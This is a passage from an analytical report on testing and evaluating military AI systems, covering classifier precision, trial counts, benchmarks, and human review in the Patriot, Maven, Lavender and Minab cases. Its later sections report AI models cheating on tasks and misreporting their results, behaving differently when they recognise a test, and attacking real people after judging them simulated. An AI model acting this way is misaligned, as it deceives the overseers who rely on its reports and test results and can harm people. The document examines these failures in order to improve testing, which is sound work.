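| Military objects | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian objects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are correct, a precision of 28 per cent. Precision is low because there are so many civilian objects that a 5 per cent error rate among them produces more alarms than all the real targets do, not because the classifier is bad at either task.

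If the developer had tested the same classifier on 500 military and 500 civilian objects, it would have raised 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 95 per cent. The vendor could honestly report that figure, and an officer could then find that nearly three in four alarms were wrong. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would not reveal the problem, because it is 95 per cent in both cases. A useless program that never raised an alarm would be 98 per cent accurate on the drone's 1,000 objects.

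To reach 95 per cent precision in the field, engineers would have to eliminate 48 of the 49 false alarms, which would require a specificity of about 99.9 per cent. They could raise the classifier's confidence threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more launchers. Commanders could instead send the drone only where other intelligence pointed to launchers. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were military, the same classifier would have a precision of 83 per cent.

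A precision of 28 per cent may be fine for a tool that tells an analyst where to look next, since it leaves the analyst 68 objects to examine instead of 1,000. It would be far too low for a list of things to bomb. Testers therefore can't judge whether a score is good enough without knowing how common targets will be and what happens after an alarm.

### Testing the people who use it

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) say in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has long concentrated on a product's performance and reliability and neglected how operators work with it. The Pentagon's manual does require testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

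The basic experiment has three arms. Analysts search some video without the classifier, the classifier searches it alone, and other analysts search it with the classifier's help. Testers know where the launchers are, so they can count the errors in each arm. Here are invented results for the 1,000 objects.

| Who searches | Launchers found, out of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
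| Classifier alone | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Analysts alone | 14 | 3 | 82% |
| Analysts with the classifier | 17 | 9 | 65% |

In this example, the analysts remove most of the classifier's false alarms but also dismiss two real launchers. With the classifier, they find three more launchers than they would alone, but wrongly flag six more civilian objects. A commander under missile attack might accept that trade if someone checks each flagged object again before a strike, but should probably refuse it if nobody does.

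Analysts can perform better in the experiment than they would in real use, because they know that someone is watching, are usually rested, and may guess that the testers have planted mistakes. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row on a night shift may look less carefully at the next one. Long sessions with a realistic share of errors give a better idea of how people will behave, but they take more of the analysts' time, which commanders are reluctant to give.

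### Testing the integrated system

A classifier that works well on an engineer's workstation can do worse on a drone. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit a small processor, which can change its answers, so the Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider the effect of compression. The radio link may also drop video frames. Even if the classifier correctly identifies a launcher, other software may place the launcher 200 metres away, beside a farmhouse.

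Small losses in reliability add up along the chain. If the classifier, the tracking software and the software that calculates coordinates each work 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three work together only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). Failures are often not independent, though. Fog can make the classifier and the tracker fail at the same moment, and a tracker can sometimes make up for a classifier that loses the launcher for a second. Testers therefore have to run the whole chain rather than multiply the scores of its parts.

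Much of this testing happens in simulation, because testers can't fire missiles around an inhabited town to see how a drone responds, or produce a blizzard on demand. The Pentagon combines live exercises, in which troops use real equipment, with virtual ones, in which people operate simulators, and constructive ones, in which software generates forces that no person controls. GAO reports that the Army Test and Evaluation Command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, which let it run far more tests than it could on the ground and simulate weather that isn't present at the range.

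A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular system, which engineers keep matched to the real one using design data and measurements. With a twin of a drone, testers could fly 10,000 simulated approaches overnight and then use their few live flights on the approaches that went worst. A digital thread connects the records of design, testing and maintenance, so an engineer can trace a strange result to the software version that produced it.

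A simulation can only reveal failures that its builders have made possible. If simulated snow reflects light differently from real snow, all 10,000 simulated flights repeat the same error, and the large number makes the result look more certain than it is. The manual requires testers to check the simulation before they rely on it. One good way is to use it to predict the results of several live flights and then see how many predictions were correct.

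### How many trials are enough?

In operational testing, an ordinary unit might take a drone on a practice mission against troops who hide, use decoys and jam its signals. These are the most realistic tests, but they are expensive, so testers want to know how few they can run.

Suppose officials want to show that the drone handles at least 99 per cent of its encounters correctly. If its true reliability is *R*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is *Rⁿ*. Testers need enough trials that a less reliable drone would be unlikely to pass them all. For a confidence of *C*, they need *Rⁿ* to be no larger than 1 − *C*, which gives

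*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole number. For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, or 299 trials. A drone with a true reliability of 99 per cent or less would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

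Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is 99 per cent reliable takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does. Each additional nine in the target, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times as many trials. A programme that can run only 29 live flights can show at most 90 per cent reliability, or one failure in ten, even if every flight succeeds.

The same formula applies to false alarms. The classifier needed a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for most of its alarms to be right. To show that it had reached that level, testers would have to run it on 2,995 civilian objects without a single false alarm, which is feasible with stored images but not with live flights.

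Testers can learn more from each flight by measuring how many metres a drone misses by than by recording a pass or a fail. The manual also tells them to use all relevant data, including results from contractors, developmental tests and simulations. This can greatly reduce the number of live trials, but the conclusion then depends on how closely the simulator and earlier versions of the drone match the one troops will get.

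The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Images from the same video are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 299 passes come from 23 clips of 13 images each, and the results within a clip have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 299 by 1 + (12 × 0.5), which leaves the equivalent of about 43 independent trials, enough to show a reliability of only 93 per cent.

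An enemy can undermine both assumptions, that conditions in the field will resemble the tests and that failures are independent. Suppose a classifier finds 99 of 100 launchers in tests and misses the one under a particular type of netting. If the enemy discovers this weakness and puts that netting over every launcher, the classifier will find none. The failures are also no longer independent, because every drone with the same model has the same blind spot. More trials of the same kind would only measure the 99 per cent score more precisely. Testers learn more from a capable opposing team that is free to look for weaknesses, although no formula can turn that team's failure to find one into a probability.

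### Monitoring after fielding

Because testing before fielding leaves much unknown, the Department of Defense manual calls for testers to support monitoring once the system is in service. Possible safeguards include automatic alerts and a way to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version if it starts to perform badly. The independent test set should also grow over time, so that surprises in the field are included in the next test.

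Monitoring a system in war is harder than testing it because engineers don't have the correct answers to compare with its output. Software can detect that the images have become darker or that a new type of vehicle is common, but not whether the system's labels are still right. Strikes provide some evidence about false alarms if someone examines the site afterwards, but there is no record of a launcher the system missed until it fires.

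One remedy is to have analysts recheck a random sample of the objects that the classifier ignored. If 20 of 1,000 objects are military and recall is 95 per cent, a check of 300 ignored objects would usually find no missed military objects. If recall had fallen to 50 per cent, the same check would find about three. The check would detect a large drop in recall but probably not a slow decline, and it takes analysts away from other work.

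### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's ordinary practice may do little to support this kind of testing. GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with how leading companies develop complex products. These companies build a basic version, test it, ask users about it and improve it, and they use digital twins to shorten each round. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment. They were largely missing from the rules for major weapons and for the faster "middle tier" of programmes, which together account for most weapons spending. GAO also reviewed documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that they had used these practices.

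The testing policies don't state whether testers get access to digital twins, so a contractor could have an excellent twin of a drone while government testers worked without it. Testers also depend on programmes to pay for digital tools, and some programmes have little money for them. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, found that the Pentagon has no common standards for representing systems and environments digitally. That makes it harder to use one service's models in another's simulations.

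Old reporting habits also slow iterative testing. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until someone had signed the final report. If engineers retrain a classifier every month, that report could describe a version they have already replaced.

The audit covered weapons in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Companies can also learn from early versions more easily, because most of their products aren't meant to kill people. GAO's explanation of delays still helps answer people who blame testers for them. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and they often attributed delays to problems found in testing. GAO argued that those problems usually result from optimistic plans, and that late testing only reveals them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations,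 partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Mystic Depot

Each programme that builds its own tests also spends money on work that others have already done, and its scores are hard to compare with theirs. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a system, called Mystic Depot, that is meant to serve several programmes. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), they want a harness and a set of government benchmarks. The harness is software that connects to any AI system, runs tests on it and reports the results in a standard form. The benchmarks are fixed tasks with rules for scoring them. Both must work with secret and top secret material, and the harness must also run on computers with no outside connection.

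The harness should also support three-way comparisons like the one with the analysts and the classifier. The government asked that no type of model or vendor get a systematic advantage, as Peck noted. Benchmark designers must break each mission into measurable tasks and use open models to set fair baselines, so that officials can tell whether a score is good (Jamison, 2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*).

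Vendors have more reason to cheat on a shared benchmark as more contracts depend on it. A vendor who learns what the tasks are can train a model to do well on them without making it better at the job. The government therefore wants benchmarks that are hard to game and that it can adapt as models change. Keeping the tasks secret would help, but vendors would then find it harder to challenge a bad question or fix the fault behind a low score.

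Companies had until 24 March to respond, and it is unclear whether any has won a contract. If the harness works, it could check a new model within days of its release, faster than any programme could arrange field trials. It would be most useful for testing the model alone and for testing analysts at their screens. An army would still have to fly the drone in the snow to find out whether ice on the lens causes the system to misidentify a bus as a launcher.

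## Why are general-purpose AI models harder to test?

A classifier that identifies launchers in images does only one task, so testers can show it images, count its errors and decide whether there are too many. A general-purpose model might be used both to format supply orders and to compare invasion routes, and good results on the first task are little evidence about the second. Its answers can change with the wording of a question, the buyer usually can't inspect its training data, and its maker may replace it before a long test is over. Some recent models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testers can still learn a lot about how well a model does one narrow task, especially when a person can check each result quickly.

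### Open-ended tasks

To calculate precision and recall, testers need to know the right answers. A brigade can defend a valley in several sensible ways, so experienced officers have to grade a planning assistant's plans, and they may disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo by a policy fellow, argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses like this one.

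The memo recommends building benchmarks around particular missions and regions instead of using general commercial tests. A benchmark for one headquarters might measure how often a model correctly identifies objects in satellite images of the region, whether its suggestions follow the rules on when troops may fire, and how quickly it responds. Vendors would have to take the tests before winning a contract. The Pentagon began a pilot of this kind with Scale AI in February 2024, and the memo recommends that government testers take over the lead from vendors. Mystic Depot could supply software for such tests, but people still have to write the tasks, and officers will ask the model for things the tasks don't cover.

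### Unstable answers

An officer who asks a model the same question twice can get two different recommendations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the company behind Donovan. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, changing only the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of questions.

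Five matching answers is a demanding standard. A model that picked one option 85 per cent of the time would meet it in only about 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵). But a tester who asked each question only once couldn't tell a stable recommendation from an accidental one.

A model's answers can also vary with the wording or language of the question. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which rewording a crisis scenario changed the models' decisions, and another in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Testers therefore have to repeat and reword their questions, which quickly becomes expensive. For example, 200 tasks with five wordings each and five runs per wording produce 5,000 answers to grade.

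### Hidden training data

Buyers of a commercial language model can seldom check whether the test questions were in its training data, because the data is very large and developers rarely disclose all of it. If testers use an old staff-college exam that has been online with its answers for years, the model may score well because it memorised the answers, then fail when an officer gives it a new problem.

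Fresh, unpublished tasks reduce this risk. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Jensen and colleagues instead published all their scenarios, which lets other researchers check their work but also lets developers train later models on the questions.

Newly written test tasks may still miss false material that an enemy has planted in the training data, known as data poisoning, because it might affect only answers about, for example, one type of radar. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that open-source models could be easier to test thoroughly, because testers may get access to their training data. It also warns that these models may be more exposed to data poisoning and to manipulation by later users.

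### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running software and sending messages. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 50-step task without error only 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Good agents correct some mistakes, so they can do better than this. But some actions, such as sending the wrong message, can't be undone even if the agent detects the mistake later.

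Testers can't judge an AI agent by its final result alone. An agent that has to reconcile a depot's stock records could order a recount or change the numbers until they match, and testers have to read the record of its actions to tell which it did. Developers now commonly use a second language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this kind of review depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

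### When a test takes longer than the model lasts

Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and argue that it is obsolete for models that do many tasks and keep changing. Hegseth's strategy makes the problem worse by asking for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of release. Suppose a company releases a new version every 30 days and the forces receive each one 30 days later. If a thorough test takes 90 days and starts when a version is released, the forces will have received two newer versions by the time it ends.

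| Day | Newest release | Version that troops receive | Test of version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | None yet | Starts |
| 30 | B | A | One third done |
| 60 | C | B | Two thirds done |
| 90 | D | C | Report ready |

Suppose a new version of a model replaces the old one every 30 days, and the test report on each version arrives 60 days after its release. Troops would use version A for a month without the results, and the report would arrive a month after they had stopped using it. Major releases are usually less frequent. If they came every 90 days, the report would arrive with 30 days of use left.

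Published research can also lag behind new versions of a model. Jensen and colleagues published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in August 2026, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Results for an old version are still some evidence about a similar new one, but testers don't know how similar two versions are until they have tested both.

A short regression test can catch a large drop in performance, but catching a small one takes many more test cases. Suppose the old version drafts 95 per cent of orders without a serious mistake. Testers need about 140 drafts from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a fall to 93 per cent, they need about 2,200 from each. If an officer takes ten minutes to grade a draft, grading the new version's 2,200 would take one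 officer about nine weeks of full-time work, and this would cover only one task.

The forces could also keep using the tested version until the new one passes, if the contract lets them. They would go without the new version's improvements for a while, but that seems reasonable where a mistake could kill someone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, there is no consensus on how often to retest a model in service. Retesting every time the version changes makes more sense than retesting on fixed dates, though some scheduled checks are also useful because the work officers give the model changes over time.

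### False statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from 2025. Leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of its short factual questions, and they invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94 per cent of the time. For example, an officer who misspells a missile's name might get a full description of a weapon that doesn't exist. These figures are too old to use as estimates for the models of late 2026.

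A single error rate can also mislead, because a model can decline to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 20 wrong. Another answers 40, gets six wrong and declines the rest. The second model's answers are more reliable, with 15 per cent wrong instead of 20, but it leaves 60 questions unanswered. Testers should report both how often a model answers and how often its answers are wrong.

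Models can also make false statements about their own work. In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a set of tasks with tempting ways to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of the cases that the grader had marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. The researcher then found that the numbers the model had reported differed from those in its code in ways that mattered.

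This quick, tentative study measured cheating, not the overall rate of false statements, so it can't replace HalluLens. But it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own report of what it did. If a planning assistant reports that it calculated a convoy's travel time, testers should look for the calculation and rerun it.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also tested how language models act in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which models played invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, but the models tested are now very old.

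*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

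Counting both sides of the games against copies, each model took part 14 times.

| Model | Reached tactical (battlefield) nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, which is how GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. In both cases, though, it had already chosen a severe nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

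GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight in games with a time limit. In one of these eight, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last. A tester who stopped after ten turns would have recorded the model as cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

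Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are less realistic but allowed them to collect 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the two Chinese models were at opposite extremes: ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM did so in 23 per cent. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. An average score would hide the fact that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely model to choose no escalation but also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

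Models may behave differently in a game than in real use. Payne's models commanded arsenals, while an officer using a model would get advice and could ignore it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne also described one side's leader to the models as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from playing that role. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format isn't meant to reproduce real use, and their questions have no correct answers. It might even be sensible to give North Korea different advice from France.

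Escalation in Payne's war game does not show that a model is worse than a person, because Payne had no human players for comparison. In an earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which Payne describes, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those models are also out of date.

I would not use any of these rates to predict what a deployed model will recommend.

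They are useful because they show which conditions change a model's advice, such as a deadline or a sentence about national survival, so testers can try those conditions before a headquarters uses the model in a crisis.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, so it is increasingly important to track what they do in use. Tests before fielding are a poor substitute for that tracking if models behave differently when they suspect a test. A model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so testers need to know whether the suspicion affects what it does.

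Some general-purpose models are harder to test because they behave differently when told they are being tested. The researcher peralice took one task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If a contract allowed cheating in at most 10 per cent of runs, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the extra line and failed without it. An armed force that had tested only Fable 5.1 would have had little warning of the next version's much larger change in behaviour.

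Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it would do properly in real use.

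Models' measured awareness of being tested has risen in some cases and fallen in others. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested 1 to 2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. Forkast reports that Apollo found a rate of 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within months.

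A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks doesn't show that it rarely recognises tests. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal workings. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

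Passing a test shows that a model can behave acceptably when it may have detected that it is being tested. This is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real operation, particularly if the test looks artificial. Testing is still useful, because a model that fails even under these conditions needs attention.

The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulation, may be more dangerous for armed forces. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Military exercises deliberately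 resemble war and often use the same software and message formats, so a model could have trouble telling an exercise from a real operation.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI researchers describe one method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model respond. The Pentagon could do the same with real staff work it has stored, so the tests would look genuine. But this wouldn't help much in testing how a model handles a kind of war that no officer has yet discussed with one.

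### Which uses can be tested well?

Supporters of wider use have good answers to many of these concerns. Nobody has to test everything a model can do before using it for one limited task, models improve quickly, and much military work is clerical, like the unclassified paperwork that staff do with the military edition of ChatGPT. These arguments are strongest where a person can check the output against something reliable before anyone acts on it.

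| Use | How someone can check the result | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting an order from a transcript | Compare it with the transcript | Yes |
| Summarising a maintenance report | Compare it with the report | Yes, if someone spot-checks the summaries |
| Calculating a convoy's travel time | Repeat the calculation with ordinary software | Only with that check |
| Ranking targets | Examine separate intelligence, often in a hurry | No |
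| Advising on escalation in a crisis | There is no agreed right answer | No |
| Acting on live networks as an agent | Read the log, perhaps after the damage | No |

AI models are improving rapidly, but each new version still needs to be tested. A current model may well calculate the movement times that Donovan guessed in 2025, but a commander needs evidence that it does so reliably. Ranking targets is a bounded task that testers can measure, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe, because a mistake can kill people before anyone finds it.

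The limits also have to hold in practice. An officer with a model approved for formatting orders can type a request for a target list into the same text box. Software that accepts only transcripts and returns only a draft order would restrict the model to the use that testers examined. Where officers need a more flexible tool, supervisors could regularly read a sample of their requests to check for untested uses.

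## Does human review in war make up for limited testing?

Human review can make up for limited testing if reviewers have information that doesn't come from the system they are checking, and enough time to use it. In the best-documented cases from war, they often lacked one or both. Governments still rely on human review. Fox News (2026) reported that when the US military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" against Iran, it added that humans make the final decisions. US policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what the person has to check.

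### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and advises its crew what to shoot at. Its software used no machine learning and followed rules that engineers had written. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

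A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria covered radar-hunting missiles from all over the world, though Iraq had only a few types. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general, but not to spot false alarms, and had no working link to a headquarters with more information. The Patriot was not solely to blame, because the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed too.

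The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms for nine real missiles. The board also found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, so the Pentagon knew about part of the problem before the war and had not fixed it.

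### Project Maven against human analysts

Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These numbers are too old to describe the current system, and they don't show how many of the errors were missed objects and how many were false alarms.

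The figures do show why it matters how the review is arranged. Suppose both are the share of real launchers found, so that Maven flags 60 of 100 launchers. If analysts look only at the flagged objects and recognise 84 per cent of the launchers among them, they find about 50. Without Maven they would have found 84, but now they never see the launchers it missed. If they search all the video themselves and then add Maven's correct flags, they could find about 94, provided that the analysts are no more likely to miss the launchers Maven misses than any others. The first arrangement is much faster, so a headquarters in a hurry is likely to choose it.

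Human approval is also a weak check when the software's detection is the main evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a US raid on the leader of Islamic State near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have been right that there was a vehicle, but object recognition couldn't determine whether the men in it were a threat.

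### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

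At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming that the target was a man would also catch only one kind of mistake. It would not have helped if Lavender had flagged a male aid worker because his name was similar to a militant's.

Abraham's sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved it for wide use. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The sources also said the army had allowed strikes on a single low-ranking militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

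The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law and the army's rules. Six sources with matching details are substantial evidence, but outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If the sources are right, a test measured the error rate and commanders accepted it.

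### Iran, 2026

The US campaign against Iran is the largest known test of human review at speed. Kane and Chaudhry say about 1,000 targets were generated in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 in that time with Maven's help. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven went on to support almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

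The best-documented error happened on the first day, 28 February, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

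The Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike, so there is no public US finding on whether AI contributed. The investigator submitted a report in April, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but it was still unreleased in late November. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). He also said that the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026).

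The UN mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and committed a war crime. The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes them as saying that the US acted with "recklessness". US officials did not reply when the mission sought information, and the White House and State Department rejected its report. The US had the same legal duty to verify the target whether software or an analyst had proposed it.

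According to leaks in press reports that the senators cited, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. People reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Three sources also told CNN that the target-development platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

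Accounts of the AI's role differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. Months later, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site in its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true. People let a record go out of date, Maven quickly passed on the old label, and other people accepted the result. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the unpublished inquiry could contradict it.

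### How long can anyone spend on a target?

Suppose *r* reviewers are on duty for *h* hours and have *n* targets to check. The time available for each target, in minutes, is

*t* = 60 × *h* × *r* / *n*

The table uses two published figures for targets in a day. The first is roughly 1,000, from the start of the Iran war. The second is 5,000, which Maven has since made possible, according to a book that Kane and Chaudhry cite. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions, because the Pentagon has not said how many people checked the targets. The table also assumes that the reviewers work in shifts around the clock and do nothing else.

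| Reviewers on duty (assumed) | 1,000 targets, one check each | 1,000 targets, two independent checks each | 5,000 targets, one check each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes | 14 minutes |

If we also assume that a careful check takes an hour, 1,000 targets a day would require about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, and 5,000 would require about 208. A large military could supply that many, but software makes it tempting to use fewer. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000 people with roughly 20. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If those 20 people shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds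 per decision.

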